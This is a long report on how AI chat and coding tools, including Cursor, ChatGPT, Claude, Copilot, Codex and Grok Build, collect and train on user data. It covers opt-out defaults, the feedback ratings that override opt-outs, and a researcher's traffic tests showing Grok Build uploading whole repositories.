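This is hard to reconcile with what Cursor had told some customers. In February 2026, its entry in the app directory of Slack, a workplace messaging service, stated that if Privacy Mode was off, Cursor might store limited usage and code data, "but never for third-party training". Cursor may have regarded Grok 4.5 as partly its own model, since SpaceXAI presented it as a joint release, but a customer reading the entry would hardly have expected the data to help train a model for another company.

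Onyxdigital could not establish whether the workflow data included private code, whether any of it came from business customers, or whether users could have opted out. Under Cursor's policy, it should not have included data from people with Privacy Mode on, and nothing in the model card suggests that it did. Anonymising the data would protect people's identities, but a company's code can reveal trade secrets without naming anyone.

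The newsletter handyai reports in *Model Drop* that Cursor accidentally included a snapshot of its own codebase in the training data, disclosed the mistake, and removed its CursorBench results from the launch materials. The mistake shows that the controls on training data were fallible, but it does not show that customers' private code leaked, because the code was Cursor's own.

Cursor revised its data overview on July 15, a week after the launch. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that Cursor added SpaceXAI to the companies whose retention policies users should consult. Cursor also deleted a sentence about sharing prompts and limited telemetry with the provider of the user's chosen model, and a footnote that exempted accounts created before October 15, 2025. Users with older accounts lost a written assurance, but because Cursor deleted the description of the sharing too, the edit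 alone does not show that it began sharing more.

Cursor (2026) announced that the purchase was complete and promised better and cheaper models, but did not mention user data. Under the September overview, Cursor still could not train on data from people with Privacy Mode on, but it could use everyone else's data to "train our models". The purchase made "our models" more ambiguous, because it could mean Composer and Tab, or every model that SpaceX now builds with Cursor's team.

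The rules are least clear for Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor developed and SpaceX introduced in August. Cursor put it under separate terms on September 4 (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). A customer, yu-iskw, asked about training on Cursor's forum in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, and a reply said that Privacy Mode does apply to Grok Bot. On its help page, Cursor answers the same question by describing Grok Bot as a separate product with its own data flows, without confirming that Privacy Mode applies.

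The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before Grok Bot was introduced. Cursor's staff considered the question serious enough to investigate, but an investigation does not establish that confidential data reached SpaceX.

Grok Build was originally SpaceXAI's coding tool for the terminal, and its upload of whole repositories worried some Cursor users. A reply in the Grok 4.5 thread reassured them that Grok Build was separate from Cursor. In November, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, which also made that separation less clear. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that the old terminal tool is now a companion to the renamed editor and runs on Cursor's agent framework.

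## What a rating or a training setting shares in ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot

ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, like Cursor, let people on individual plans turn off training on their data. But ChatGPT and Claude users who do this can still share a whole conversation for training by rating one answer in it. The default setting also matters, and both Anthropic and GitHub have changed theirs since August 2025.

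### Ratings that override an opt-out

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that turning it off does not remove saved chats. Even with the setting off, clicking thumbs up or down lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation.

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training gives one answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. For example, a thumbs-up for a cover letter could let OpenAI train on all forty messages of a conversation that also covers a blood test and a quarrel with a sister. Meta's reward model for Love reactions used less context than that.

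Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's individual plans. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs rating, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on this feedback. For someone who has refused training, a rating can therefore extend storage from the normal 30 days to up to five years.

Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Removing the ID does not remove a name or an employer that the user typed into the conversation. Anthropic also leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat.

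Rating is optional and the companies publish the rule, but to a user who has opted out of training, a thumbs icon looks like a way to judge one answer, not a request to make an exception. Users who know the rule can limit what they share by repeating the question in a new conversation and rating the answer there.

It is also unclear what counts as feedback, because OpenAI gives the thumbs buttons only as an example. In *Don't even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt*, a paying user asked whether beginning the next message with "Good job" would count too. Researchers treat such messages as feedback when they train on chat logs, but OpenAI may read its own terms differently.

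Both companies make other exceptions. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that help enforce its usage policy. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that supports more sensitive work, even when the user has switched training off. It says this strengthens its safeguards against cyber misuse. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on full environments, and the ChatGPT switch does not change it.

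Users can keep a particular chat out of training by using ChatGPT's Temporary Chat or Claude's incognito mode. OpenAI may still keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and if the user saves it, their usual training setting applies.

### Three requests for feedback in Claude Code

Claude Code asks for feedback in three ways, and each shares something different. These were the rules in May 2026, according to Anthropic:

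| | Session rating | Question after the rating | /feedback command |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic receives | The rating alone | The transcript, those of any subagents, and the raw session log | The full conversation history, including code |
| Storage | No period given | Up to 6 months | 5 years |
| Permitted use | Measuring satisfaction, not training | Improving Claude Code, not training | Improving products and services |

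With the question in the middle column, Anthropic asks permission to look at the session transcript. The transcript leaves the computer only if the user selects "Yes", so a user can report a bad session without sending the source code. Selecting "Don't ask again" stops the question from appearing again. Users in organisations with zero data retention never see it.

The /feedback command has the least precise rule, because "improving products and services" could include training a model. Before the change of August 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation not to train generative models on feedback from Claude Code, and kept the transcripts for only 30 days because they might be sensitive. Anthropic's *Data policies*, in the autumn 2025 version, gives a period of five years and omits the promise. Anthropic may never have trained on these reports.

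The session rating caused confusion when it was new. In September 2025, the user who had asked about "Good job" had opted out of training but still saw the survey in Claude Code, and pressed 0 to dismiss it. The user reported that a message then appeared for about two seconds, with thanks for the feedback and for helping to improve Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic's consumer rules allowed training on feedback, the user concluded that even dismissing the survey might hand the session to Anthropic, and advised others to ignore it.

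The documentation from that autumn did not mention the survey. In a later version, Anthropic explained that the survey recorded only a number or the dismissal, and that the company could not use the responses for training. Under that rule the fear was unfounded, but the mistake was easy to make because Anthropic had used "feedback" for a thumbs click that shares a whole conversation, and then apparently for a survey that shares none of it. Later still, Anthropic added a separate question asking for the transcript and left the rating itself unchanged.

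### Claude's new training switch

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on the chats of Claude's individual users unless they submitted feedback or explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, introduced a training setting for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when used through those accounts. New users choose during signup. Existing users got a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller text, a training switch that was already on.

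Users initially had until September 28 to decide, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025), published on the day of the announcement. Anthropic later gave the deadline as October 8. After that date, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The label is mostly right, although an ordinary opt-out includes users who do nothing, whereas Claude's users had to click something. People who pressed "Accept" on the new terms of service also agreed to training, unless they had noticed the switch and turned it off.

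The change took effect immediately for anyone who accepted early. It covers new chats and coding sessions, and old ones that the user resumes, according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training.

Anthropic also keeps data longer if the user allows training, for five years instead of 30 days. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay from January 2026, objected that users of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini tool could not view or delete individual transcripts on the companies' servers. In its example, someone asks an agent to build a note-taking app in a documents folder, forgetting that one of the notes is a medical record. The agent reads it, and the user can then only close the account or turn training off and wait for the transcript to expire. Anthropic's documentation now describes how to delete individual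 sessions of Claude Code on the web, which run on Anthropic's machines, but not sessions on the user's computer.

Anthropic said it made the change because user data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It published no measurements to support either claim. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the move, Anthropic referred the reporter to the announcement.

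*The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests why coding sessions are especially useful to collect. A chatbot's developer often cannot tell whether a user left satisfied. In a coding session, the agent runs tests, and the user tries the program and reports what is broken or too slow, so the transcript records success and failure even if nobody rates anything. The essay describes itself as speculative and does not show how Anthropic uses such transcripts, but its argument fits Cursor's experience with edits that users kept and follow-ups expressing dissatisfaction.

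### Copilot's change of April 2026

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many programmers store their repositories, announced a similar change on March 25, 2026. From April 24, it would train on data from people using Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The change now also covers Max, another individual plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

The Copilot data includes prompts, outputs, and whether the user accepted or changed those outputs. It also includes the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the repository's structure, how the user navigates it, and thumbs ratings. GitHub may keep the data for up to five years, though often for less.

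GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the contents it stores when nobody is using Copilot on them. If a programmer uses Copilot on three files in a private repository of 500, GitHub may train on the snippets Copilot processed from those three, and on file names and the repository's layout, but not on the contents of the other 497. GitHub explained the phrase in its announcement, but a reader who saw only "we do not train on private repositories" could easily have taken it for a broader promise.

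Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, users who do not opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. The affiliates must respect an opt-out, and GitHub does not pass the data to outside model providers for their own training. Opting out stops only future collection. Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement remained opted out.

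GitHub mainly argued that models learn things from real use that they don't learn from public code and hand-written examples. It expected more accurate and secure suggestions and better bug detection, and added that its approach matched industry practice. It had some evidence from the previous year, when it began training on interaction data from Microsoft employees. It reported "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages" from that training.

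That evidence is thin, because GitHub gave no figures and did not name the languages. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean more useful suggestions, since a model can raise the rate by showing fewer bad ones, as Cursor's Tab did. GitHub also argued that data from a wider range of people would help with a wider range of work. That is plausible, since Microsoft's employees are hardly typical of all programmers. But it is a reason to collect data from more people, not to collect it by default, and GitHub did not show that volunteers would have supplied too little.

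HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* reported 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments in GitHub's discussion thread soon after the announcement. It also noted that developers did not want to provide free training for tools that might replace them. People angry about a policy are more likely to comment on it, so the thread is poor evidence of what Copilot users in general think.

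### Why business accounts are exempt by default

All three companies treat business customers differently:

| | Training on individual plans | Training on business plans | If an employee rates an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Off by default | OpenAI receives it for training only if the organisation has opted in |
| Claude | The user chooses, and the 2025 pop-up had the switch on | Off by default | Anthropic may train on the conversation |
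| Copilot | On by default | Excluded | Excluded |

GitHub's stated reason is that its data protection agreement with business customers continues to govern their accounts. There are probably commercial reasons too. A company's code and documents may contain trade secrets or its own customers' data, and a buyer of thousands of licences can refuse to sign, whereas an individual can only accept the standard terms, change a setting or leave.

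Price alone does not explain the difference, since ChatGPT Pro, Claude Max and Copilot Pro+ are paid plans too. Some individuals pay for business terms just for the protection. The user who complained about Claude Code's survey was spending $50 a month on a two-seat ChatGPT business account, instead of $20 on an individual one, without needing the second seat. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that coding subscriptions may be cheap partly because the companies get data in return. If so, business customers cover more of the cost with money, but none of the companies has confirmed this.

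The business exemption for Claude does not cover feedback. In its article for business customers, Anthropic says that if someone reports a bug or clicks a thumbs button, it may train on the chats and coding sessions concerned. It stores the conversation for up to five years, as it does for individuals. One employee can therefore share a conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise protect. An owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching off a setting called "Rate chats". At OpenAI, the organisation decides whether to share feedback, evaluation data or API traffic, and can set this for a single project.

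Like Cursor's Privacy Mode, the exemption applies to the account, so an employee who uses a personal plan can leave company code unprotected. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, a response to GitHub's change, forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval in advance.

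GitHub has closed part of this gap. It does not train on paid organisations' repositories, even when someone opens them with a personal plan, or on the interaction data of anyone whose account belongs to or collaborates with such an organisation. A freelancer who keeps a client's code in a personal repository is not covered and has to opt out in the settings.

### How many people change the default

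OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub have not said how many of their users switch training off. The best evidence on defaults comes from a related choice that website owners make. They can ask AI companies not to train on their pages, usually by adding a line to a file called robots.txt, but the provider that hosts or builds the site often writes that file for them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries. The opt-out was present on 60 to 95% of a provider's sites when the provider had turned it on, and on at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves.

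If chatbot users behaved like these website owners, a training setting that was off by default would bring in data from at most 21,000 of every million users. One that was on by default would bring in data from 600,000 to 950,000, at least 28 times as many. The real difference may well be smaller, because many website owners never look at robots.txt, whereas Claude's users at least had to dismiss a window. The providers in the study also differ in more than their defaults. Still, a gap near this size would explain why a company that wants data cares so much about the default.

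In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) report a mid-2024 survey of 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least once a week. In the survey, 54% did not know whether companies could use their data to improve models, and another 10% believed that companies did not. Only 14% knew that they could opt out.

In a newer survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, reported by PPC Land in August 2026, 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that companies train on their chats. DuckDuckGo promotes itself on privacy, so it has an interest in such a result. It also questioned different people in a different way from the earlier survey, so comparing the two cannot show whether awareness has grown.

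People can know about the setting without using or understanding it. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) studied people who talk to chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants who were shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations before. Many were confused about how training works, and people shown this control were less willing to use the chatbot than people shown one for deleting their chats. Deletion is easier to picture than a training opt-out, which users have to judge without seeing the process it affects and which leaves the chat on the company's servers.

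People who leave the training setting on may still mind sharing their chats. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, 82% of whom called their chats sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. Changing the recipient, the country or the purpose, such as training future models, fighting terrorism or personalising advertisements, made no detectable difference to how acceptable participants found the sharing. They found it more acceptable only when the user had given informed consent, or when someone had anonymised the conversations or removed personal details.

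These were opinions about imagined cases, and the same people kept using ChatGPT, 47% of them for questions about health. But the opinions suggest that users care about being asked, and users are barely asked when training is on by default. A company cannot tell from the setting alone whether someone agreed to training or never saw the question.

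## OpenAI Codex and permission to train on full environments

OpenAI's Codex has its own training setting, "Include environments", which the ChatGPT switch does not change. It applies to the workspaces where the agent carries out its tasks.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records only what happened in one attempt at a task. In a copy of the environment, a new model can try something different, such as opening another file at step 12, and get a real result from every command.

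Repeated attempts also let a developer compare several answers to the same request. Cursor could not do this with Tab because each request produced one suggestion and one reaction. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Training subtracts this average from each score to adjust for the difficulty of the task, which is the same for all eight attempts. It therefore reinforces each success with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.25.

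Hard tasks need many more than eight attempts, because if every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but a 98% chance in 200. A transcript of one session on the same task would most likely record a failure.

But tests cannot replace the user's reactions. They check only what somebody thought to test, and a model can pass them with code that nobody would want to maintain.

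OpenAI trained the first Codex model, released in May 2025, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. Those environments almost certainly did not come from Codex customers, because the product had not launched when the model was trained.

### From a repository to a training task

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project as a pull request, a set of edits that others can review before accepting. Suppose a programmer at an online shop submitted a pull request that fixed a bug that applied discount codes twice, and added a test for it. An AI developer with a copy of the repository can go back to the version just before the fix, ask a model to repair the bug, and run the programmer's test on the result. The pull request therefore supplies a task, a way to check the answer, and proof that a solution exists.

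Chen, Chawa and colleagues (2026), in *MindForge*, describe a system that uses AI agents to automate this conversion. It starts with a repository, the version before a change, and the change itself, and then works through these steps:

1. It copies the repository as it was before the change and removes all later history, so that the model cannot look up the fix.
2. An agent that can only read files identifies the programming language and version. A second agent installs the dependencies, meaning the outside software that the project needs.
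3. The second agent writes a script that returns zero if the bug is fixed and another number if it is not. It also writes a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the environment on any machine.
4. The system rebuilds the environment from the recipe, out of the agent's reach, and runs the script before and after the original fix. The script must fail the first time and pass the second. A language model also reads the script, in case it returns the right number without really running the project's code.
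5. The system separates the original fix from its tests, so that a developer can add the tests without giving away the answer.

The script's result can then serve directly as the reward. Chen and colleagues ran the system on about 3,900 pull requests in four programming languages. It built working environments for just over 1,900, or 49%, and about 1,700 remained after the last step. In what they call a preliminary analysis, the researchers attribute the failures in building environments to pull requests that added features, which need more demanding checks than bug fixes do. If they are right, tasks made this way will give a model more practice at fixing bugs than at adding features.

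The first task from a repository takes the most work. When the system moves on to an older change in the same project, it reuses the setup that worked before, which leaves the agent much less to do. A project with a long history can therefore supply many tasks with fairly little effort per task.

An open-source tool, *Repo2RLEnv*, similarly replays past pull requests and rewards the model for passing the test that each original pull request made pass. Its design also includes two methods that need no past fixes. In one, the tool deliberately breaks the code, keeps the changes that make at least one existing test fail, and has a language model write a matching bug report. In the other, the language model invents a plausible problem and the tool alters the code to create it. The design also covers private repositories, but so far only the replay of pull requests works from start to finish,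 and only for Python.

Public code already provides many environments. Chen and colleagues cite SWE-Universe, a system Alibaba used to build almost a million. Private environments could still be useful because they contain the projects people actually bring to an agent, and a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in earlier training. A user who has set up a workspace for Codex has also done some of the installation work in step 2.

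### What "Include environments" covers

Codex can work on the user's computer or in OpenAI's cloud. For a cloud task, it clones the repository into an isolated workspace, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*. Users can also send a task from their own machine to the cloud along with their current work, which may include unfinished changes. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the workspace contains the code at the chosen version and the user's setup scripts.

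The environment for a cloud task is therefore on OpenAI's machines regardless of the user's choice about training. The "Include environments" setting controls only whether OpenAI may train on it.

In its article on data controls, OpenAI applies the setting to "additional context from your Codex environments", but in its article on how it uses data, it refers to "training on full environments". The first phrase could mean a few extra files, while the second suggests the whole workspace, and OpenAI defines neither. OpenAI states in both articles that neither the ChatGPT switch nor opting out through its privacy portal changes the setting.

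The articles do not say whether this permission is on or off by default. Time Columns' *Where to Check Codex Limits and Remaining Usage*, an anonymous blog post, places the switch under "Data Controls" in the Codex Cloud settings as of May 16, 2026. With the switch off, the screen indicated that OpenAI was not using environment data to improve its models. The post does not say whether the switch was off by default.

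OpenAI's other settings do not resolve the question, because their defaults differ. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes a comparable setting in its web browser, which lets the company train on the pages a user visits:

| Setting | What OpenAI may train on | Default on individual plans | Link to ChatGPT's general setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the model for everyone | Conversations | On | This is the general setting |
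| Include web browsing | Pages visited in Atlas | Off | Available only if the general setting is on |
| Include environments | Codex environments | Not stated | None |

It is also unclear which plans have the setting. Every ChatGPT plan includes Codex, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, but Free and Go users cannot run cloud tasks. Eligible Plus and Pro users can, and so can customers on business, healthcare and education plans if their organisation's settings allow it. If "Include environments" covers only cloud workspaces, it would have no effect on the Free and Go plans. The default exemption for business customers presumably protects their environments too, although OpenAI does not mention environments in that promise.

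OpenAI does not explain in these articles whether an "environment" includes a project folder on the user's own computer, or the repository's history as well as its current files. It also does not say how long it stores environments used in training, or whether it has trained on any customer's environment.

### Vincent's case that users work for free

OpenAI can learn a lot from coding sessions even without the environments, because the transcripts show whether the code worked. In *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Nick Vincent argues that people who use coding agents therefore perform valuable "data labor" for AI companies.

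Vincent adds that using agents makes people's workspaces more useful as training data. Agents make tests easy to write, so a hobby project that would once have had none may now have several, and each test makes the session more informative. People who use agents heavily also start to reorganise their files to help the agent find things, which gives them better results and gives the company better-organised material if they allow training.

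Not every session is useful in this way. Vincent concedes that an agent may write bad tests that the user never looks at. Most of this is also arguably work people would do anyway, since anyone who wants a working program has to try it out. The work is partly paid if users get cheaper subscriptions in return. Vincent suggests that outsiders could estimate what the data is worth by comparing subscription prices with the normal price of the same usage.

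The objection about effort does not address Vincent's other concern, that a company can use the sessions to train agents that copy how a person makes decisions and solves problems. Removing names and email addresses would not prevent this, because the useful part is how the person works. A programmer may therefore help train a replacement even if the company protects their identity perfectly.

Vincent also warned that people who allow training might be contributing their entire repository, and perhaps every file on their computer. This is usually an exaggeration for transcripts alone, which contain only what the agent opened or what its commands printed, but it is much closer to the truth for a full environment. Yet Vincent described Codex as offering one choice, whether to help with training, and did not mention a separate setting for environments.

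Vincent advised users to opt out of training for now, even if they like the companies and their products. In the longer run, users could pool the transcripts stored on their own computers and sell them to AI companies, if someone first works out how to remove private information. Vincent also proposed a service that runs agents on a temporary machine, leaves the transcript only with the user, and then wipes the machine.

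### Deleting a session since January 2026

Vincent complained that users could not delete individual transcripts, but OpenAI has since allowed this for at least some Codex sessions.

In June 2026, a user called zorimo complained on OpenAI's forum that users could archive Codex Cloud sessions but not delete them. The thread, *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, lists what a session can contain, including private repository names, error logs, code changes and passwords included by accident. A forum representative called the matter "still under discussion" and later promised to raise it with OpenAI's engineers.

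By July, OpenAI had published *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, which explains how to delete them permanently. Users must archive a chat before they can delete it from the settings page. This improves on the situation Vincent described, but it may not help zorimo, who was using Codex Cloud in a web browser and found its sessions listed separately from archived chats. Anthropic's change for Claude Code is also only a partial improvement.

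Deleting a conversation may also leave the environment in place. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* explains that deleting a Cloud Agent's conversation does not delete the snapshots of its virtual machine's disk. Users cannot delete these snapshots on demand, which expire 90 days after their last use. Cursor's data governance page gives a different impression, because it describes deleting the copies of repositories when the agent finishes.

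### One permission or two

Separate permissions let people share one kind of data without the other. Someone may be happy for OpenAI to learn from a question about sorting a list, but not from the whole codebase behind it. Cursor's Privacy Mode does not offer that choice. If it is off while a Cloud Agent is running, Cursor collects "prompts and dev environments to improve the product". Users who see a separate "Include environments" setting also learn that OpenAI might want more than the conversation.

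But people who turn off "Improve the model for everyone" may reasonably believe they have turned off all training. OpenAI encourages this mistake in its article on using Codex with a ChatGPT plan. It tells Plus and Pro users that it may train on their conversations unless they turn off training in ChatGPT's data controls, but does not mention "Include environments". Even people who look for exceptions can miss this one. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 guide to what the training switch leaves on, covers ratings, memories, connected apps and uploaded files, but not Codex environments.

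The harm from this confusion depends on whether "Include environments" is on by default, which OpenAI has not stated. If it is on, someone who opted out of training in ChatGPT may still be allowing OpenAI to train on entire workspaces. If it is off, people who never find the setting give no permission through it. OpenAI could remove the uncertainty by adding one sentence to its help article that states the default.

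OpenAI could also copy Atlas, where the setting for web pages is off by default and available only when general training is on. Turning off training in ChatGPT would then turn it off for environments too. The drawback is that nobody could share an open-source project while keeping their chats private, which independent settings allow. This seems a smaller problem than accidental permission, because people can correct an accidental refusal at any time, whereas OpenAI cannot easily remove what a model has already learned.

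Neither arrangement lets users choose which projects to share, as one Cursor user wanted. A programmer might gladly share a hobby game but have no right to share a client's payroll system.

### Other people's data and secrets

An environment often contains material that belongs to people who never see the setting, so one user's permission doesn't mean that all of them would agree. A test folder may hold real customer records that somebody copied to reproduce a bug. The project's history usually includes the name and email address of every contributor, and part of the code may belong to a client.

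If users enter passwords and access keys in the designated part of a cloud environment's settings, OpenAI makes them available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. This does not remove passwords written in ordinary repository files or left in the project's history. MindForge would not remove those old passwords from the history either, because it deletes only the history after the chosen version.

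Training a model to imitate files teaches it to reproduce them more directly than training it on test results does. But successful attempts at a task can still contain code or data from the files, and training on test results makes those attempts more likely. The developer also has to keep the environment for as long as it wants to reuse the task, so one permission to train can lead to long storage.

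OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but it gives no details for environments. Cleaning an environment is harder than cleaning a conversation, because the programs in it have to keep working. If a filter replaces a customer's name in a database but not in the test that looks for it, the test will fail even when the model's code is correct.

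## Grok Build's upload of whole repositories

In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab found that the coding agent Grok Build was uploading whole repositories from users' own computers, even when the task did not need them. Codex users, by contrast, choose to put their code on OpenAI's machines when they run a task in the cloud. Grok Build was then the terminal tool of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI); the Cursor editor later took the same name. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes tests of version 0.2.93 and gives the commands for repeating them.

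### How to see what a tool sends

A coding agent encrypts its connection to the company's servers, so someone watching the network can see how much data leaves the computer but not what it contains. To read the contents, cereblab ran Grok Build through mitmproxy, a program that relays traffic between an application and the internet and presents its own security certificate in place of the server's. The proxy could decrypt, record and forward each request because cereblab had set the computer to trust that certificate and Grok Build did not require a particular one. The log also included the server's replies, where a code of 200 means the server accepted the request.

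cereblab also put a unique string of text in each file of a test repository. If one of these markers appears in a recorded request, the contents of that file have left the computer.

Simpler methods can mislead. cereblab first measured only the network traffic of the main Grok Build process, saw less than 1 MB, and concluded that the large uploads were failing. It retracted the claim because a separate process handled the uploads and some of the data went straight to Google's servers. The folder where Grok Build queues files for upload doesn't show whether an upload succeeded, because it empties either when the upload succeeds or when the program stops trying to send it. A proxy removes only the encryption of the connection, so it would not reveal the contents of files that a tool encrypts before sending them, as the coding tool ZCode did.

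### One channel for the model, another for storage

Grok Build sent data through two channels. The first carried the conversation and the contents of any files the agent had opened. Every agent whose model runs on a company's servers needs a channel like this. The second carried files to storage, whether or not the model used them.

In the clearest test, cereblab planted a marked file in a real project and gave Grok Build the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build still sent the project through the storage channel as a git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history, and the server accepted it. From the captured bundle, cereblab restored the project's four recorded changes and 47 files, including the marked file with its text intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

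The software around the model made the upload, and an instruction to the model did not affect it. The upload therefore does not mean that the model disobeyed. In a separate run with a similar prompt, the marker from an unread file appeared nowhere in the model's channel.

cereblab also tried a 12 GB repository of random files. The model's channel carried about 192 KB, while the storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, nearly all of it in 73 pieces of about 75 MB. The server accepted every piece. Random data can't be compressed, so the model could not have received those files in 192 KB. The uploads even continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the server was refusing to run the model. cereblab stopped recording before the upload ended, so the test does not show whether all 12 GB would have gone through.

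The storage channel carried about 27,800 times as much data as the model's channel. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) gives a similar figure for how much the upload exceeded the task's needs. The ratio is so large because cereblab had filled the repository with files that no task required. The bundle from the first real project was only about 152 KB. The comparison shows that the size of the upload depended on the repository, not the task, but it is weak evidence of how much a typical user sent.

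Grok Build was set to send the files to a Google Cloud Storage bucket called grok-code-session-traces. The bucket's name appears in the program, and a list of files that Grok Build had prepared for upload gives each one an address in that bucket. Outsiders could not see what the bucket contained, but SpaceXAI later promised to delete the data it had retained, which confirms that it had stored some.

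### Secrets and deleted history

Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in a file called .env. In a test, the agent read a .env file containing a fake access key and database password, and Grok Build sent both through the model's channel unmasked. cereblab also found them in a session archive that Grok Build had queued for storage. The fake values did not look like real keys, so Grok Build may still have had a filter for keys in familiar formats.

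The bundles also contained deleted secrets. If a programmer commits a password to a repository and later deletes it, a bundle made afterward still contains it. The Hacker News (2026) therefore advised users to replace any credential that the agent had read or that had ever been in a tracked file. Deleting the uploads would not make an exposed password safe again.

A git bundle does not include files that nobody has committed to the repository. The Hacker News concludes that ignored files, which programmers tell Git to leave out, were safe if nobody had ever committed them. cereblab did not test ignored files and made no claim about them.

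Some users may have sent much more than a repository. In a comment on cereblab's analysis, a user called wetlink reported finding 339 queued codebase uploads in the logs of a second computer. In one of the sessions, Grok Build had treated the user's entire home directory as the project. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who reported seeing the tool upload SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database and private photos. A git bundle is unlikely to contain such files, but wetlink's logs refer to compressed archives of the codebase, which could have contained them. This evidence is weaker than cereblab's captures, because a queued upload may never finish and the second report is based only on the user's own account.

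### Which settings stopped the uploads

Grok Build had several privacy controls, and they governed different things:

| Control | What it governs | Evidence about uploads |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" switched off | Training | cereblab found that the whole repository still went to storage |
| The /privacy command | Whether SpaceXAI keeps coding data | cereblab found that it did not block sending |
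| disable_codebase_upload in the user's settings file | Uploads of the codebase | wetlink found that it stopped them, even with uploads forced on elsewhere |
| Two telemetry switches in the same file | Session records, including files the agent read | wetlink found that they worked unless another setting overrode them |
| Zero data retention | Storage, for a whole team | SpaceXAI says it stored no code or session records; cereblab tested only consumer accounts |

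The server still sent Grok Build a setting that enabled uploads when "Improve the model" was off. SpaceXAI nevertheless said on July 15 that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected", and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company always respected users' privacy settings.

These statements are consistent with the test results only if SpaceXAI did not count "Improve the model" as a way to disable uploads. The switch in the settings file worked, so anyone who found it could have kept a repository on their own computer. But most people worried about their code would have looked for a privacy option in their account, and the obvious one there controlled only training.

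The switches in the file were also easy to misjudge. wetlink first reported that Grok Build ignored the two telemetry switches, then found that other settings on the test computer had been overriding them. A guide that comes with the program describes the two switches, but in October 2026 xAI's *Reference*, the company's public list of settings, included neither them nor disable_codebase_upload.

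Accounts also differ on when the /privacy command became available. cereblab lists it among the changes SpaceXAI made after the analysis. Gergely, in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter article *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, describes it as a hidden command the company had not told users about. Either way, few users could have relied on it before July.

SpaceXAI's guide to business use did not mention repository uploads when Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to software products, archived it on June 28. The guide describes a session in six steps, from the user's prompt to the history saved on the user's own disk. In it, the company promises teams with zero data retention that it keeps no prompts, code or responses "at the inference layer", the part of the system that runs the model. That wording does not cover a separate storage channel, but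 SpaceXAI's July statement did.

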